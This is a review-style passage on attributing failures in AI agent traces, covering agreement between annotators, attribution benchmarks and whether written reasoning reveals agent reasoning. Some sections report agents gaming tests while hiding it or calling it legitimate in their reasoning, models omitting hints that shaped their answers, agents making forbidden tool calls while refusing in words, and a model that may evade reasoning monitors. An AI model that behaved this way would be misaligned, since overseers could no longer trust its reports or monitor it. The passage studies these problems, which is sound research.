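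## Whether readers can agree on the step that caused a failure

Many of the explanations so far depend on someone picking the step where a run went wrong. *Failure as a Process* used annotators to do this for terminal tasks, and Gan and colleagues used reviewers for web tasks. If other careful readers would have picked different steps, a finding such as the median decisive error falling at step 7 depends partly on who read the records.

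### Defining the cause

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, defines the cause of a failure by what would have happened otherwise, and several later studies have adopted its definition. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state it formally. Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Keep everything before step t unchanged and let the agent carry on from there. If the run now succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest decisive error:

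t* = min { t : Z(t) = 1 }

Here Z(t) is 1 if the run succeeds after the correction at step t, and 0 if it still fails.

Several steps of the calendar run would probably pass this test:

| Corrected step | What the agent does instead | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for all code that subtracts one time from another | Finds both functions and repairs both |
| 2 | Opens `event.py` as well as `export.py` | Sees the same fault twice and repairs both |
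| 4 | Looks for similar code before editing | Repairs both |
| 6 | Looks for similar code before submitting | Repairs the second function late |

Under this definition, step 1 is the root cause, even though searching for "duration" was a sensible way to begin. Applied literally, the definition will often pick out one of the first few steps, because a well-chosen action near the start can make almost any failed run succeed. Readers avoid this by considering only steps that look like mistakes, but they must then use their judgement to decide what counts as a mistake.

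A failed run may also have no step that qualifies. Suppose the bug report had also asked for a new date format, and the agent had overlooked this. Correcting the choice of file would leave the format wrong, and correcting the format would leave the second function broken. No single correction would make the run succeed, so by this definition the failure has no cause. This may be fairly common, given how many of Wang and colleagues' failed runs had a second, independent fault.

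Agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next, so a run might succeed six times out of ten after a correction. The definition sets no threshold for how many successes are enough.

Other benchmarks define the step differently. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), it is the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. In TraceElephant, it is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. *Failure as a Process* marks three separate steps. Under the *LongRCA Bench* definition, the step in the calendar run would probably be step 2, where the agent chose one file. Under TraceElephant's, it would be step 6, because the agent could have recovered at any time before it submitted.

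Few researchers make the correction and rerun the agent. Most labels come from people or models that read the finished trace and estimate what a correction would have done. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give the example of AgentLocate, which adopts the counterfactual definition but has a judge reason about the log without rerunning the agent. They argue that nobody can tell from a finished trace alone whether an event caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

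Pakhomov and Nijkamp also had two language models each classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a saved state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three. The gap was wider for papers that changed an agent's history or state in any way during a run, with counts of 22 and 13. The second model used a stricter boundary, and differences like this are also a common reason that readers of traces disagree.

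### How often people choose the same step

The best evidence on human agreement comes from LongRCA Bench, which contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Of these, 128 are on SWE-Bench Pro, 42 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 177 on WebArena Verified, and the rest are mostly travel planning. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science read the task, the complete trace and the test result. Each named the step that caused the failure and the role responsible (in a team of agents, for example, the planner or the coder).

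For 294 of the runs, more than one student gave a label. Pairs of students chose the same role 66.1% of the time and exactly the same step 40.3% of the time. Allowing a difference of up to five steps raised agreement on the step only to 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart.

These figures imply that only about 12% of pairs differed by six to 20 steps, so students tended to choose either nearly the same step or steps far apart. If they had agreed on what went wrong and differed only on where it began, most of the differences would have been small. Many pairs must therefore have blamed different events.

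We can use the 40.3% to estimate how often a single student is right. Suppose each failure has one right answer and students make their mistakes independently. If a student is right with probability p, two students are both right with probability p², so p can be at most the square root of 0.403, or about 63%. A student's accuracy would be lower than that if students sometimes agreed on a wrong step, or if some runs were much easier than others.

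The two annotators in *Failure as a Process* agreed much more closely, but they started from the same draft labels, and their runs averaged only 42 steps. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study received factual summaries from a model to help them navigate the trace, but no suggestion of the cause. Their lower agreement probably better reflects how well independent readers would agree about a long run.

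Disagreement also affects the reference labels that researchers use to score models. In the main round of annotation, only one student's label was available for 747 of the 1,041 runs. The researchers later re-examined all 1,200 runs and removed 60 because the label was ambiguous, invalid or poorly supported. Such a check can remove plainly wrong labels, but a reviewer who reads a plausible explanation may accept it without noticing that another step was just as plausible.

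Some benchmarks accept more than one valid attribution for a failure, as Xu and Gao (2026) note in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. MP-Bench is built around such cases, based on the observation that different analysts can reasonably blame different steps of the same run. A benchmark with one reference step marks all but one of these analysts wrong.

### Scores for naming the exact step

Several benchmarks test whether a model can find the cause of a failure by itself. Who&When has 184 failed runs by teams of agents. *Who&When Pro* (2026) is much larger, but its failures are artificial. The researchers exactly replayed the start of a successful run and then injected an error, so they knew where each failure began.

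*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 126 of the Who&When runs. The best method found the exact step in 45.2% of them. The worst found it in 4.8%, which is below the 11.9% for random guessing. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program on the labels of each benchmark in turn. The program scores each step by the words and word fragments in it, then selects the step with the highest score.

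The table shows the best result in these studies for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Errors | Average steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who&When Pro* | 12,326 | Injected | 7.5 | 90.9% (Duan and colleagues, November 2026) |
| Who&When | 184 | Natural | 22 | 45.2% (Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Natural | About 27 | 27.1% (Duan and colleagues, November 2026) |
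| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Natural | 156 | 24.1% (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) |

Accuracy is lower on benchmarks with longer runs, but length may not be the reason, since the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, their definitions of the cause and whether the method had trained on similar labels. Within LongRCA Bench, methods did best on the shortest runs, but their accuracy didn't fall steadily as runs got longer.

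Two smaller collections, TRAIL with 148 traces and AgentRx with 115 failed runs, also have human labels. The AgentRx runs come from structured workflows, incident management, and web and file tasks. Its labels identify the first critical error from which the agent didn't recover and assign it to one of nine categories. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) later adopted these categories.

Models have become better at finding the step that caused a failure. In 2025, *AgenTracer* reported that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate. Scores on natural failures are now several times higher, but they depend heavily on how researchers present the trace. On a 200-run sample of LongRCA Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 17.0% of runs when it received the whole trace in one prompt. With Zhang and colleagues' method, it found the step in 30.0% of runs, and Kimi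 K3 found it in 31.5%.

In their method, a model first summarizes the log in segments and proposes suspicious steps. The method then retrieves the original text of those steps and any earlier instruction that one agent gave another. Finally, the model decides whether the error was already in the instruction or began when an agent carried it out.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method found the exact step in 38.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro software runs, compared with 1.6% for a single prompt. On the WebArena Verified web runs, the figures were 33.3% and 16.9%. The method found the right step in about 34% of the 347 software, terminal and web runs, compared with 24.1% of runs in the whole benchmark.

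Part of the gain on software probably comes from matching the annotators' rules. If an agent faithfully carried out a faulty instruction, the annotators had to identify the instruction as the cause of the failure. The reference step was such an instruction in 41 of 80 sampled software and terminal runs. A method that fetches the instructions passed between agents therefore has a short list of likely answers. It may do less well when a single agent works alone, as in most of the software studies described earlier, because there are no such instructions to fetch.

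### Injected and natural errors

Injecting an error into a run can avoid this disagreement, because the researcher knows which step was changed. *Who&When Pro* also includes a successful run for comparison, which shows that the injected error caused the failure. But injecting an error can leave signs in the trace that are unrelated to why the run failed, and a judge can score well by finding those signs.

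Xu and Gao found a clear example in their October 2026 audit. *Who&When Pro* includes 311 runs by ALFAgent, which plays text-based games. *Who&When Pro* created the errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run resume. The agent's written reasoning was missing from the resumed part, so in 310 of the 311 runs the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning. A rule that picks this step is 99.7% accurate without using the content of the run, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% when given the whole run.

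The faulty step could also be identified from its wording alone. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step. It found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 smolagents runs, where the reasoning normally continued to the end. The wording isn't necessarily an artefact, since a careful reader could also spot a plainly absurd error from one step. But if this classifier gets a near-perfect score on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show that a judge has checked a step against the rest of the run.

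Xu and Gao tested whether judges used the missing reasoning by having another model write plausible reasoning for the steps after the error. This moved the last step with reasoning to the end of the run but left the error where it was. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. Two small Qwen models trained on the benchmark's labels had scored nearly 100% on the original runs, but the smaller lost about 98 points and the larger lost between 31 and 36. They had learned where the reasoning usually stopped, which wouldn't help anyone debug a real agent.

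The difference between injected and natural errors shows up in AFTraj, a benchmark that includes both. Its test set has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. A method is correct if it raises its first alarm at the first faulty turn. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Injected | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads only the words of the current turn | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
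| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Classifier that reads a Qwen model's internal activity | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier have the same overall score, but on natural failures GPT-4.1 is right almost three times as often. The two classifiers had trained on other runs from the same collection, so they could have learned what injected errors look like. The type of task may also matter, because all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from non-coding tasks. When Xu and Gao looked only at non-coding tasks, the gaps shrank and were no longer statistically clear.

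These results cast doubt on the 90.9% in the earlier table. Duan and colleagues' program relies on the wording of individual steps, much like Xu and Gao's classifier, and its accuracy fell to 27.1% on the natural failures in TraceElephant. It also had fewer steps to choose from on *Who&When Pro*, about six per run compared with 27 in TraceElephant, so injection isn't the only possible reason for the drop.

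Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. They planted faults in real software runs by changing which earlier event a step depended on. A simple program that looked only for traces of the editing found every changed step, so they did not count results on this data as evidence. A few hundred natural runs with imperfect labels are more useful for learning how well a judge will do on real failures than thousands of runs with planted faults and perfect labels.

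The scoring method can also mislead. In Aegis, another benchmark Xu and Gao audited, the task is to identify which agents in a team were at fault. With partial credit, blaming every agent every time scored 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only exactly correct answers counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### When the trace leaves something out

Readers can also disagree because the trace doesn't contain enough information to show which step caused the failure. TraceElephant tests this by comparing complete traces with ones that leave out the agents' inputs and other context. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) reports that the complete traces improved attribution by up to 76.5% (presumably a relative improvement).

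Zhu and Pu's own benchmark separates noticing a failure from finding where it began. In each run, a chain of components has to update one database record. The researchers made one component choose a valid name for the wrong record. The later steps worked properly, so no error appeared until a final check found that the system had updated the wrong record. The 216 faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in which component made the wrong choice and at which step.

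With the full log, five frontier models found the step that caused the failure in 33.8% to 97.2% of runs. Zhu and Pu then reduced the log to what monitoring software typically keeps, such as the type and status of each step. The models could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but none found the step that caused the failure in more than 0.5% of cases.

When the researchers hid only the content of the choice, every model scored zero. Random guessing would occasionally have been right, so the models probably picked later steps, where the damage was visible. In the calendar run, hiding the content would leave a log that shows that the agent opened a file but not which one.

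Once the choice was hidden, the two logs in a pair were identical, so the only defensible answer was that the evidence didn't identify one cause. Two of the five models named a cause every time, even when the prompt told them to check whether the evidence supported one. The same prompt reduced unsupported answers from the other three by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. A judge's confident answer therefore doesn't show that the trace contained the necessary evidence. The faults were artificial and of one general kind, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary software or web traces.

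### Labels by people, models and rules

Agreement is much higher on some questions than on which exact step caused a failure. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for failures on a software benchmark, and they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. The best LLM judge, GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run the code and the tests, had a kappa of 0.83 with people. The table shows these results beside those from LongRCA Bench, where the model's answers come from Zhang and colleagues' method.

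| Question | People with one another | Model with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Was the agent or the task at fault? | Kappa 0.93 | Kappa 0.83 |
| Which role was responsible? | 66% | 51% |
| Which step, to within five? | 50% | 37% |
| Exactly which step? | 40% | 24% |

The two studies used different runs and measures, but the order of difficulty within LongRCA Bench is clear, and models have the most trouble where people do. The 51% for roles is only 11 points better than always naming the most common role for each type of task, which would be right 40% of the time.

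Weaker judges in *Verifying the Verifiers* erred mostly by attributing the agent's mistakes to the task, and they generated plausible but made-up defences of the agent. GPT-5 had a similar bias on τ-Bench Airline. Averaging over many runs wouldn't cancel out these errors, so it would still exaggerate the share of failures due to bad tests.

The list of permitted answers can also affect agreement. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had eight models diagnose short traces, either by choosing from a list of categories or in their own words. Removing the list could substantially change how often the models agreed with the intended labels. Claude Opus 4.7 had written both the traces and the labels, and nobody had checked them against human judgement. The program that converted the free answers back into categories may also have caused some of the change.

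Fixed rules always give the same label to the same trace, so they are attractive for anything a program can check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to check whether a coding agent broke a file's syntax, changed code it should have left alone, or deleted files without being asked. It uses an LLM judge to assess whether the agent read the right files, made needless changes to its environment, wasted resources or followed the instructions.

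Labels assigned by a program deserve more trust than labels assigned by a judge. Do and colleagues used a program to compare files and found that agents changed the user's code when they shouldn't have in up to 50.5% of cases. They also report that agents failed to read the right files in up to 98.5% of cases, but this figure depends on the judge and on a strict definition. An agent that reads all the required files and one unnecessary file gets the same label as an agent that misses a required file.

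A rule can label traces consistently and still label some of them wrongly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models use the results that their tools return. It labeled each trace by majority vote between two LLM judges and a rule that checked whether the returned value appeared in the answer. By the rule alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 used its tools correctly in 68.9% of tasks, slightly behind the small model Qwen3.5-9B at 70.4%. By majority vote, Haiku scored 76.5% and Qwen 70.0%. The rule probably missed answers in which Haiku expressed the value in other words. The judges also differed, with one giving scores about six points lower than the other on average.

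When a run has several faults, its category can depend on the order in which the rules are applied. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) assign each failed run to the first of seven categories whose rule matches. The first four categories involve visible errors, such as a call that the software rejects, and the last three cover runs that end quietly with the wrong result. A run with both kinds of fault therefore always counts as a visible error. Another researcher could apply the same rules just as consistently in reverse order and get a different distribution of failures from the same runs.

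Labels for rare faults need particular care, whoever assigns them. The judge used by Do and colleagues found needless changes to the environment in at most 0.5% of smolagents' code-writing runs. Suppose Anna and Ben look for a rare fault in 100 runs. They both mark one run, Anna marks two others and Ben marks three others. They agree on the one run they both marked and the 94 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 95%.

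Anna marked 3% of the runs and Ben 4%. By chance they would both mark a run 0.12% of the time (0.03 × 0.04) and both leave it unmarked 93.12% of the time (0.97 × 0.96). Chance agreement is 93.24%, so kappa is (0.95 - 0.9324) / (1 - 0.9324), or about 0.26. Nearly all of their agreement is on runs that neither marked, and they agreed on only one of the six runs that either of them marked.

Kappa is unstable with so few cases. If Anna had marked one of Ben's three runs instead of one of her own two, kappa would have been 0.56. Researchers who report agreement on a rare fault should therefore say how many runs each reader marked and how many both marked.

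### Using an approximate answer

A developer may not need the exact step. Zhang and colleagues' method came within five steps of the reference in 37.4% of runs. Its answer and the five steps on either side make up about 7% of an average run in LongRCA Bench, so the method does roughly five times as well as choosing a place at random. If the cause isn't in those 11 steps, the developer has lost little time and can read the rest.

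This works only if the developer can recognize the cause when they see it, and the students' disagreements suggest that this is often difficult. In a long trace, a wrong suggestion may also be convincing enough that the developer stops searching. Suggesting several separate steps would reduce that risk more than suggesting one step and those around it, because readers who disagree tend to choose steps far apart.

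The disagreement may not matter much for repairing a single run. One reader could blame step 2 of the calendar run and another step 6, and correcting either would probably have led to a working patch. It matters more when someone adds up the labels from hundreds of runs to decide what to improve, because the two steps need different remedies.

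## Whether actions and written thoughts reveal the agent's reasoning

Readers who agree on the step where a run went wrong may still disagree about why the agent took it. Labels such as "misunderstood the bug" and "false premise" describe the agent's reasoning, but a trace contains only the model's input and output text.

### Four claims about one step

Suppose an online shop prints the wrong total on its invoices. An agent runs a test, and the output contains an error from a function in `tax.py`. The agent writes "The invoice code adds up the total incorrectly" and edits `invoice.py`. The fault is in `tax.py`. Someone reading this step could make four kinds of claim about it:

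| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | It edited `invoice.py` | The recorded command, and the file before and after |
| What information it had received | The test output naming `tax.py` was in its input | The exact input to the model at that step |
| What it said it believed | It wrote that the invoice code was wrong | The original text of the thought |
| What produced the action | A mistaken belief about the invoice code led to the edit | An experiment that changes the suspected cause and checks whether the action changes |

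An agent's actions and written thoughts are easy to check if the log is complete. It is harder to tell what information the agent had, because the scaffold may have shortened or removed earlier text, including the agent's own thoughts. The standard chat formats for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models delete earlier reasoning from the input at each new turn, as Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) explain in *Computation, Not Memory*. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that keeps all its earlier reasoning. If the shop agent had written "the tax function looks suspicious" ten steps earlier, a reader would have to know whether its earlier reasoning was kept before concluding that it had ignored that suspicion.

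The cause of the action is the hardest to establish. At least three explanations would leave the same actions in the trace, and possibly the same thought:

- The model misread the test output and concluded that the fault was in the invoice code. This conclusion led to the edit.
- The word "invoice" in the bug report made the model likely to edit `invoice.py` before it had written anything. The thought only justified that choice.
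- The model would have named `tax.py` if someone had asked where the error came from, but this information didn't affect which file it edited.

Clearer test output might help a model that misread it, and a reworded bug report might help one that was drawn to the word "invoice". Neither change would help much if the model had the right information but didn't use it.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found apparent examples of a model not using information it had. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to move through a small grid, collect a key and pass a locked door to reach a goal. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked about the same position separately. The model also often changed its preferred move partway through its reasoning, but at least one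 of its answers about the grid changed from wrong to right or the reverse in only 14 of 682 such changes. A direct question may itself make the model consider the wall, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had identified the wall when it chose its move.

### What written thoughts add

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's actions alone may reveal an invalid step without showing whether the agent recognized a weakness in the test and exploited it. An agent that deletes a failing test may have thought the test was outdated, or it may have wanted to pass. Written thoughts can support one explanation over the other, as when GPT-5.2 wrote about what the hidden tests on SWE-bench Verified would check.

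Agents' actions usually match their written thoughts. Bouzenia and Pradel compared each thought with the action that followed it in their 120 runs. They counted a mismatch when the action didn't carry out the thought, such as when an agent planned to run the tests for a bug and then ran unrelated ones.

| Agent | Mismatches in successful runs | Mismatches in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
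| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 4.8% |

A single mismatch between an agent's written thoughts and its actions can prolong a run by many iterations. In one run, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The run continued until iteration 38, although the correct patch had been available at iteration 6.

Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with one of its ten successful runs. But the failed runs were nearly twice as long, which gave the agent more opportunities for one. With only ten successes, the difference could also be due to chance. These agents are old by current standards, and RepairAgent used GPT-3.5. The newer Nemotron model that Sandha and colleagues studied also sometimes acted against its own stated analysis, but they counted affected runs, not steps.

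An agent's written thought can match its action without having produced it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make this point about driving models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Reasoning and action should agree if the reasoning produced the action, but they can also agree if the model arrived at the action some other way and wrote reasoning to fit. The shop agent's thought and edit match under all three explanations.

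Messages to the user can be a worse guide than thoughts. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools with access to protected data, then tried to persuade them to misuse the tools. In 219 of about 4,500 runs with a prompt that stressed safety, the agent refused the request in its final message after attempting a forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira describe this as refusing and acting at the same time, but they scored only the final message, so some agents may have changed course after seeing the data. In a third of the planned runs, software blocked forbidden calls, and an agent that reported the block might have been counted as refusing.

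An agent's written reasoning can also disguise what it did. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes agents that submitted code written to game the test. In their reasoning, the agents either did not mention this or presented it as legitimate.

### Tests on questions and answers

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the answer or action. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes that most tests of faithfulness have used language models answering questions, not agents.

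One way to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

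Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model, so the Anthropic figures don't apply to models in general. The rates also depend on what counts as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

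Written reasoning that omits a hint may still be accurate in what it does say. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, because any short account of a model's computation must leave something out. When they allowed models more computation, the models mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

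*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how a model's written reasoning can help produce its answer but leave out something that influenced that reasoning. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to consider next, and a hint can bias each one slightly. The word "invoice" could have affected the shop agent in this way. The agent's thought would then have led to the edit, but a reader would not know where the thought came from.

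Another method is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a system based on GPT-4o answer questions step by step. A program replaced the first step with its opposite and let the system continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions. Khanzadeh calls the system an agent, but the test involved only answering questions.

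Khanzadeh concludes that reasoning about familiar facts mostly doesn't determine the system's answer. In one example, the system had to start its reasoning by denying that humans cause global warming, and it still reached its original answer. But the system wrote new reasoning after the altered step, and Khanzadeh acknowledges that it often noticed the contradiction and returned to the usual answer. In those cases, the later reasoning may have corrected the planted error. The percentages are also uncertain, because the paper mentions both 500 questions and an audit of 30 reasoning traces, and 30 traces are too few to produce all three percentages.

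### Tasks that need long working-out

The lower figure for mathematics suggests that written reasoning matters more when a model can't simply recall the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) criticizes the usual tests for not separating cases in which a model needs to write out its reasoning from those in which it merely tends to. (Chain of thought, or CoT, is another name for written reasoning.)

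METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) made this distinction. The researchers first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then made the clues harder to use. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a phrase plus 4,002. The model had failed each of the mathematics problems in all ten earlier attempts, so a correct answer showed that it had used the clue.

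METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. The model plausibly omitted both its working and any mention of the clue in only three of them.

METR's standard of faithfulness is weaker than Anthropic's. If a model wrote that it had seen a calculation in a dream and then wrote out the steps, METR would count the reasoning as faithful because it included the steps, even though it gave a false source for them. When METR required models to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues. The weaker standard is often enough for diagnosing a failed run, since a developer mainly needs to see which step of the reasoning was wrong.

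METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect when a model had used a clue, given the problem and the model's reasoning but not the clue itself. The o3 judge detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on simple clues, which models often didn't mention. A reader can therefore sometimes infer an influence that the reasoning leaves out. But METR used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and influences may be harder to detect in ordinary runs.

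*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models. When a simple hint pointed to a wrong answer, models more often chose that answer without mentioning the hint than they chose it with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. When the hint required calculation, the increase was at most five points. Dhoot acknowledges that some models may have ignored these hints because they couldn't decode them.

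Most of the models Dhoot tested needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they may be able to take more steps without writing anything down, but so far they often write out steps they could do silently. Even when a model could decode a hint silently, it hid its use of the hint less than 30% of the time.

This suggests that some thoughts in a single run are better evidence of the agent's reasoning than others. An agent tracing a wrong total through several functions probably has to write down intermediate results or run commands that reveal them. It can choose which of two files to open first without writing or running anything that shows why. A trace may therefore be good evidence of how the agent diagnosed the bug but not of why it opened a particular file first. Some early errors are quick judgments of this kind, such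 as assuming that a `cd` command that printed no output had worked.

### Tests on agents

The few experiments on agents have mostly used small models in artificial environments. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two such models decide whether to call a tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from a model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. It scored above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The right decision is often obvious from the request and the list of tools, so this result doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

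The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from calling a tool, which changed up to 79% of its decisions. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool was one for setting the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play the song. When pushed towards calling the tool, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. Someone reading this trace would probably conclude that the model had misunderstood the tool, even though the researchers had caused the call.

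The written reasoning may still have contributed to the decision. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. The push continued while the model wrote, so the reasoning may have strengthened the push's effect.

In October 2026, Mouseli and Moayedi tested agents on a multi-step task: moving unlocked log files into an archive without touching any locked file. The agent was sometimes told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work this out from earlier events. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was about 2%. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

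The researchers then took 400 saved situations for each model and varied the text just before the command. The table shows the share of attempts that broke the rule. Each figure is based on 25 to 128 attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different run | 82.1% | 40.0% |
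| A correct table of locked and unlocked files | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The dots show that extra text alone didn't help. The table of locks is even more relevant to reading traces, because the models often moved a locked file despite having the correct information in their input. So an agent that acts against information in its input has not necessarily overlooked or misread it.

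Mouseli and Moayedi also built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version. The result for Qwen3.5-9B was similar, at 41 of 104, but swapping had little effect on that model when the lock had changed during the run.

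When the researchers instead edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair. The models seemed to follow the plans in their reasoning more than the facts stated there. A thought such as "I will move this file now" may therefore be better evidence of what led to an action than "this file is unlocked". This could make labels such as "false premise" less reliable, since they usually depend on a stated fact.

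Transplanted reasoning also redirected Okcu and colleagues' grid agent. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move.

In ordinary runs, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, but new text could still change it after that. When the researchers added a sentence recommending the model's second choice, its preferred move changed in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% certain.

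These experiments are good evidence that written reasoning can drive an agent's actions, but they don't show why the agent wrote that reasoning. Neither the file task nor the grid task resembles repairing a large program or using a real website.

### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Researchers can run such experiments only if they can insert text into a model's reasoning or read its internal activity. This is one reason the evidence comes mainly from small open models. When a model runs on a provider's servers, researchers may get its full reasoning, a summary or nothing. Cartagena and Teixeira could see the reasoning of only two of the six models they tested, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

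*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which open-weight models followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases, while someone who also read the reasoning would have missed it in 11.8%. The share of cases in which only the reasoning or only the answer acknowledged the hint varied greatly between models. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

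A summary of an agent's reasoning can leave out the details needed to diagnose a failure. The shop agent's full reasoning might show that it had considered `tax.py` and rejected it because another test of that file had passed. If the summary reads "Found the fault in the invoice code", a reader can't tell whether the agent overlooked the error message or considered and dismissed it. A summary might also leave out contradictions, making mismatches between thoughts and actions look rarer than they are. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, that is only weak evidence that the full reasoning didn't mention it. This could affect Dhoot's high figure for GPT-5.5 if the judge had to rely on summaries of that model's reasoning.

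Access to the full reasoning may not be enough with newer models. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially less well than GPT-5.6's. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. An agent that fails to fix a bug usually hasn't been told to evade monitoring, so the finding matters more for detecting deliberate shortcuts than for diagnosing ordinary mistakes.

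### Wording labels as claims about behaviour

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by labelling what the agent did with the information it had. *SWE-Trail* (2026) takes a similar approach, instructing a model to compare a successful and a failed run of the same task and find the earliest lasting difference relevant to the outcome. The model must cite actions by number, must not claim that every difference caused the outcome, and can answer that the evidence supports no meaningful difference. But one of the paper's categories is a change of "hypothesis", which a reader can only infer from the agent's words and actions.

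Other instructions require a judge to infer even more than the record shows. Fan and colleagues had a judge classify each action on Terminal-Bench by its purpose, and failed actions also by what the agent was trying to do. The purpose of an edit may be harder to identify than that of a file search, which is usually plain.

The table rewords some common labels, using invented details:

| Label | Claim about behaviour |
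|---|---|
| Misunderstood the bug report | The report mentions invoices and receipts, but the agent changed and tested only invoices |
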